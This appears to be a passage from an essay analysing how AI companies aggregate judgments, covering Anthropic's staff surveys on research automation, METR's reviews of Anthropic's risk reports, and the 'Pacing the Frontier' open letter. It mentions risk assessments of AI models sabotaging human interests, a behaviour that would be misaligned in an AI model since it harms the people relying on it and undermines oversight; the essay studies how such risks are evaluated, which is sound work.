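The discursive dilemma arises among people whose individual views are consistent, but several of these respondents apparently contradicted themselves. Asking them to reconcile their answers was sensible, since a group is unlikely to reach a coherent result when its members' own views are inconsistent.

Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied that the model was more capable, so the number who thought it could replace a researcher could fall from five but could not rise. If two of the other eleven had pictured a more senior job than the question described, and would have said "likely" about the entry-level one, nobody would have found out. Following up with everyone, or with a random few from each group, would have corrected mistakes in both directions.

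METR also worried that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a direct message than in a survey. It had no reason to think the follow-ups put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of them. The five probably misunderstood the question or changed their minds, as Anthropic reported, but the evidence comes from Anthropic itself, which wanted to know whether it could rule out the threshold.

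METR also thought the survey's wording might have influenced the answers. Anthropic told staff at the start that the survey was one of its main inputs on whether the model needed ASL-4, the next level of safeguards. The most important question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the framing, the follow-ups and the small sample minor issues. It was more concerned about whether staff can judge such things at all. Its earlier randomized trial of how AI affects programmers' productivity had left it sceptical of what people report about AI's effect on their work.

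METR's other significant criticism of the survey was that its lowest answer was "unlikely within 3 months", which meant any probability below 50 per cent. Someone who thought the chance was 1 per cent had to tick the same box as someone who thought it was 45 per cent. If "already possible" counts as 100 per cent, the average credence could have been anywhere from 22 to 66 per cent in the first answers and from 0 to 53 per cent after the follow-ups, with the last figure depending on the person who did not answer. METR suggested adding an option such as "less than 1 per cent" or letting people write any number.

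The official wording became stronger at each stage. Fifteen survey participants thought it less than 50 per cent likely that *modest* improvements would be enough for the model to meet the threshold. Anthropic's report said that no participant believed the model met the threshold, and left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements. It then concluded that the risk of catastrophe was very low. The survey could not show that the chance of crossing the threshold was very low, though the risk of catastrophe could still be low because a model that crosses the threshold may do no harm.

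Anthropic did not treat the survey as conclusive. It said the case for ruling out the threshold was weaker than for any previous model, and it promised a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage human interests. Its policy would have required such a report if the model had crossed the threshold, along with a level of security that Anthropic was already applying. A company can make a disputed premise matter less by taking the precautions it would need if the premise were false.

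The survey may also contain a discursive dilemma, but outsiders cannot tell because Anthropic did not publish how many respondents mentioned each weakness they saw in the model. Staff mentioned several, including poor taste in choosing simple solutions, trouble revising plans when new information arrived, and losing track of large codebases. Suppose that an entry-level researcher needs to do all of these things well and that only a minority of respondents doubted the model on each one. Majorities would then credit the model with every ability, while 11 of the 16 respondents denied that it could do the job. Anthropic avoided this problem by asking directly whether the model could replace such a researcher, which is a good choice if staff are better at noticing that the model would fail in the job than at agreeing on why.

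### Eighteen answers about Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic repeated the survey two months later for a more capable model. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, one of 18 participants thought the company already had a replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer. Another four thought there was a 50 per cent chance it would have one after three months of work on the surrounding software.

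This time the company did not ask respondents to clarify their answers. It suspected that doing so would lower the numbers, as it had for Opus 4.6. That inference is weak, because the Opus 4.6 numbers could not have risen.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 16 | 18 |
| Replacement already possible, at first | 2 | 1 |
| Thought it might be possible within three months, at first | 3 answered "likely" | 4 gave a 50 per cent chance |
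| Follow-up | All five who did not answer "unlikely" | None |
| Official conclusion | Threshold not crossed | Threshold not crossed |

Five people in each survey gave an answer that counted against the official conclusion. Anthropic removed all five answers from the published result in February but kept them in April. The April record is more useful to outsiders because it shows that staff disagreed. If the other 13 people all put the chance below 50 per cent, the average across the 18 was between 17 and 53 per cent.

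The April survey mattered less to the official conclusion, however, because Anthropic had by then rewritten its policy. A model now crossed the threshold if it could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress, for instance by doubling the pace. The survey still asked about an entry-level job. A "no" is good evidence that a model cannot replace the whole research staff, but it does not rule out that the model could speed up research without replacing anyone.

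Anthropic says it based its conclusion mainly on its experience using the model in everyday work. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and watched how research was going, judged that Mythos Preview did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. The company admitted that the basis for this judgment was hard to explain to others, and published examples of the model's mistakes to illustrate it.

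Anthropic combined the answers of 16 people in February, but in April it relied mainly on one official, who had listened to many others. One person can easily form a consistent view, but readers cannot tell how the official weighed the five dissenting answers. Anthropic said it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model, and readers could learn more about the doubt from that statement than from the survey's totals.

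### METR accepts the conclusion but not the argument

Anthropic used the Opus 4.6 survey again in its February 2026 Risk Report, a document setting out why it thought the danger from its models was low. In May, METR (2026) published its review of the section on automated research and development. METR rated Anthropic's claims separately, so its view of each step is on record:

| Part of the argument | Anthropic's claim | METR's view |
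|---|---|---|
| Premise | Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, the point of fully automating research in key fields | Agree |
| Connecting rule | If so, the risk from automated research is low for now | Uncertain |
| Conclusion | Neither Opus 4.6 nor any weaker Anthropic model poses more than a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in some field | Agree |

METR had two reasons to doubt the rule. First, Anthropic had looked mainly at AI research because it assumed a model would automate that before other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it, and said it lacked the expertise to check fields such as biological weapons itself. Second, METR pointed out that AI could advance dangerously fast before it automated everything, for example if AI systems ran all the experiments, wrote all the code and analysed the results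 while people still chose the direction of research.

METR accepted the premise and withheld judgment on the rule, but still accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low. This is consistent because METR had other reasons for accepting the conclusion. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do such research, and the model had been in public use for months without credible reports that it had substantially automated any risky field. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

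Anthropic and METR could therefore agree on the level of risk, but different evidence would change their minds. If a better survey found that most staff put the chance of replacement at 40 per cent, Anthropic's argument would lose much of its support, more than METR's would. A credible report that somebody had automated a field of weapons research with Opus 4.6 would undermine both arguments.

METR's agreement in May also does not show that Anthropic had adequate evidence for its decision in February. METR was right to count the months of public use that had passed without trouble, but Anthropic had to judge the risk before release, when it could not know how that use would go. Evidence of this kind will not exist for the next model until that model is in use, and by then serious harm may have happened.

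A similar gap appeared two months earlier, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's separate report on the danger that Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It also thought it would have been less confident if the model had not already spent weeks in public use without major incidents. In both reviews, METR's doubts about the argument would have counted for more if it had been writing before the release.

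METR is also a group, and its reviews give a single rating for each claim. Readers can't tell whether "uncertain" means that every reviewer was unsure or that half agreed and half disagreed. Several reviewers could each have doubted a different part of Anthropic's argument. The ratings show that METR's official position is consistent, but not whether anyone at METR holds it.

Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the May review, though METR says Anthropic requested no redactions. For future reviews, METR wants to allow redactions but not vetoes. Anthropic had allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would probably have noticed if it had never been published. This makes it less likely, though still possible, that readers see only favourable reviews.

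Risk reports do not automatically receive outside review either. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, thezvi (2026) noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps govern the company, could have requested an external review but had not. He thought it should at least request one next time. Without one, readers have no second opinion on whether the company's reasons support its conclusion.

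### The pilot sabotage report and its reviewers

Anthropic tried out this kind of review in 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the company reported a very low, but not fully negligible, risk that the models it had deployed by that summer would act against human interests in ways that substantially contributed to a later catastrophe. It published the report with reviews by METR and by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for flaws in the company's safety arguments.

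The agenda was much longer than in the staff surveys. Anthropic divided the danger into nine pathways and argued that each contributed little risk. It also made three general claims about the limits of Claude Opus 4 and about its aims, which supported its case across all nine pathways. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) rated these claims, the rule connecting them to the overall risk, and the report's conclusions:

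| Part of the argument | Number of claims | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| General claims about the model | 3 | Agreed with one, mostly agreed with two |
| Risk from each pathway | 9 | Agreed with all |
| If all nine contribute little, the overall risk is low | 1 | Agreed |
| Conclusions about the risk and the models covered | 3 | Agreed with all |

METR thought Anthropic might be overconfident about two of its general claims, which slightly lowered METR's confidence in the overall result. It still accepted the result, partly because of its experience with earlier models and partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities. In 2026, METR also agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but had less trust in some of Anthropic's reasons.

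METR also complained that Anthropic had not made clear how much each piece of evidence mattered. It wanted the report to identify which evidence, if wrong, would change the conclusion. In the theory's terms, Anthropic had listed many premises but left unstated part of the rule connecting them to the conclusion. Two readers who doubted the same general claim could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the conclusion still held.

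Anthropic and METR discussed the drafts before publication. An earlier version of METR's review contained 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version contained 3 significant and 9 minor ones, some of them new. Anthropic therefore dealt with many of the objections, but it published the report while some remained.

Publishing the reviews beside the report, as a court publishes separate opinions, seems better than insisting on agreement about every step. A long negotiation might have produced wording that each side could accept for its own reasons, and readers would not have known which claims METR doubted. Publishing the reviews also gives outsiders one named reviewer's judgments on 16 connected claims, which no staff survey has provided.

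With nine pathways, a group could also approve a model that every reviewer considers dangerous. If nine reviewers each objected to a different pathway, every pathway would pass by eight votes to one. Nothing suggests this happened at Anthropic or METR.

### A letter that people could sign for different reasons

On 28 July 2026, employees of several leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) described it as a request for the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (MLex, 2026) reported that the signers wanted the government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

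*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the public list of signers as it stood that day, with 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employees accounted for 533, OpenAI for 330, Google for 191 and Meta for 62. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, as well as engineers, account executives and a recruiter. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (thezvi) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

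The letter opens by saying that AI could make the future dramatically better but that this is not guaranteed, and that it is hard to predict exactly how much automating AI research would speed up progress. On timelines, it says that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". Someone who thinks automation is twenty years away can accept that sentence, because it reports the companies' belief, and that belief is only that they *could* be close. A signature therefore does not show whether the signer accepts S.

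The request is just as accommodating. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause, and summarizes its argument as being that no company or country can slow down alone. People could support the development of these tools for quite different reasons:

- one thinks that alignment is intractable and wants to use the tools as soon as they exist;
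- one thinks that alignment is tractable but needs more time than competition will allow;
- one doubts that a slowdown will ever be necessary but thinks that governments should be able to arrange one.

These people disagree about T and would probably vote differently on whether to build, but all three could sign. Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements work the same way. The arrangement is harmless as long as the question is whether to develop the tools, but the signers would have to face their differences when somebody proposed using the tools.

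An open letter cannot produce a discursive dilemma among its signers about its own contents. If they all mean what they sign, they all accept every sentence, so the majority's views on those sentences are consistent as long as the text is. But the text can include only what all the signers are willing to accept. Ann, Ben and Cara could sign a letter saying that decisions about powerful AI need better tools, but not one saying whether S and T are true.

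The signatures are a poor substitute for a staff poll because the list omits people who declined to sign, never saw the letter or feared the consequences. Some may have signed because their chief executive had. The 533 entries from Anthropic show that many of its employees supported the request, but not what share of the staff did or why. Only 70 of the 1,134 signers left a public comment, and the other 94 per cent or so gave no reasons of their own on the list.

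### What outsiders would need to see

These records show that people can reach the same conclusion for different reasons, and that a company can change its staff's answers, or at least the published count, by questioning some employees again. Neither is a discursive dilemma, and demonstrating one inside an AI company would require each employee's judgments on both the premises and the conclusion, which none of the published records includes.

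| Record | What the public can see | What a test for the dilemma would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 survey | Totals for replacement, a summary of productivity estimates, and common weaknesses | Each person's judgment of each ability, linked to their answer on replacement |
| Mythos Preview survey | Totals for replacement and a list of weaknesses | The same, and each person's view of the new threshold |
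| METR's reviews | One rating for each claim | The ratings of individual reviewers and of Anthropic's own staff |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Signatures and 70 comments | Everyone's views on timelines, alignment and building, including those of people who did not sign |

The DeepMind team's poll had a similar gap, because sorting each row of answers hid which ones came from the same person. The lack of a documented case is therefore weak evidence that the dilemma is rare at AI companies, and no evidence that it is common. An outsider who finds an odd official position should first consider simpler explanations, such as a miscounted answer or a vaguely worded question.

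Anthropic may already be able to check one case. It found conflicting answers about Opus 4.6 by comparing each respondent's answers, so it must have had individual responses. If it asked everyone about the same abilities, it could count how many people credited the model with each ability and how many credited it with all of them. Publishing every combination of answers might identify individuals, since there were only 16 participants, but these totals would be enough to show whether a majority credited the model with each ability while no majority credited it with all of them.
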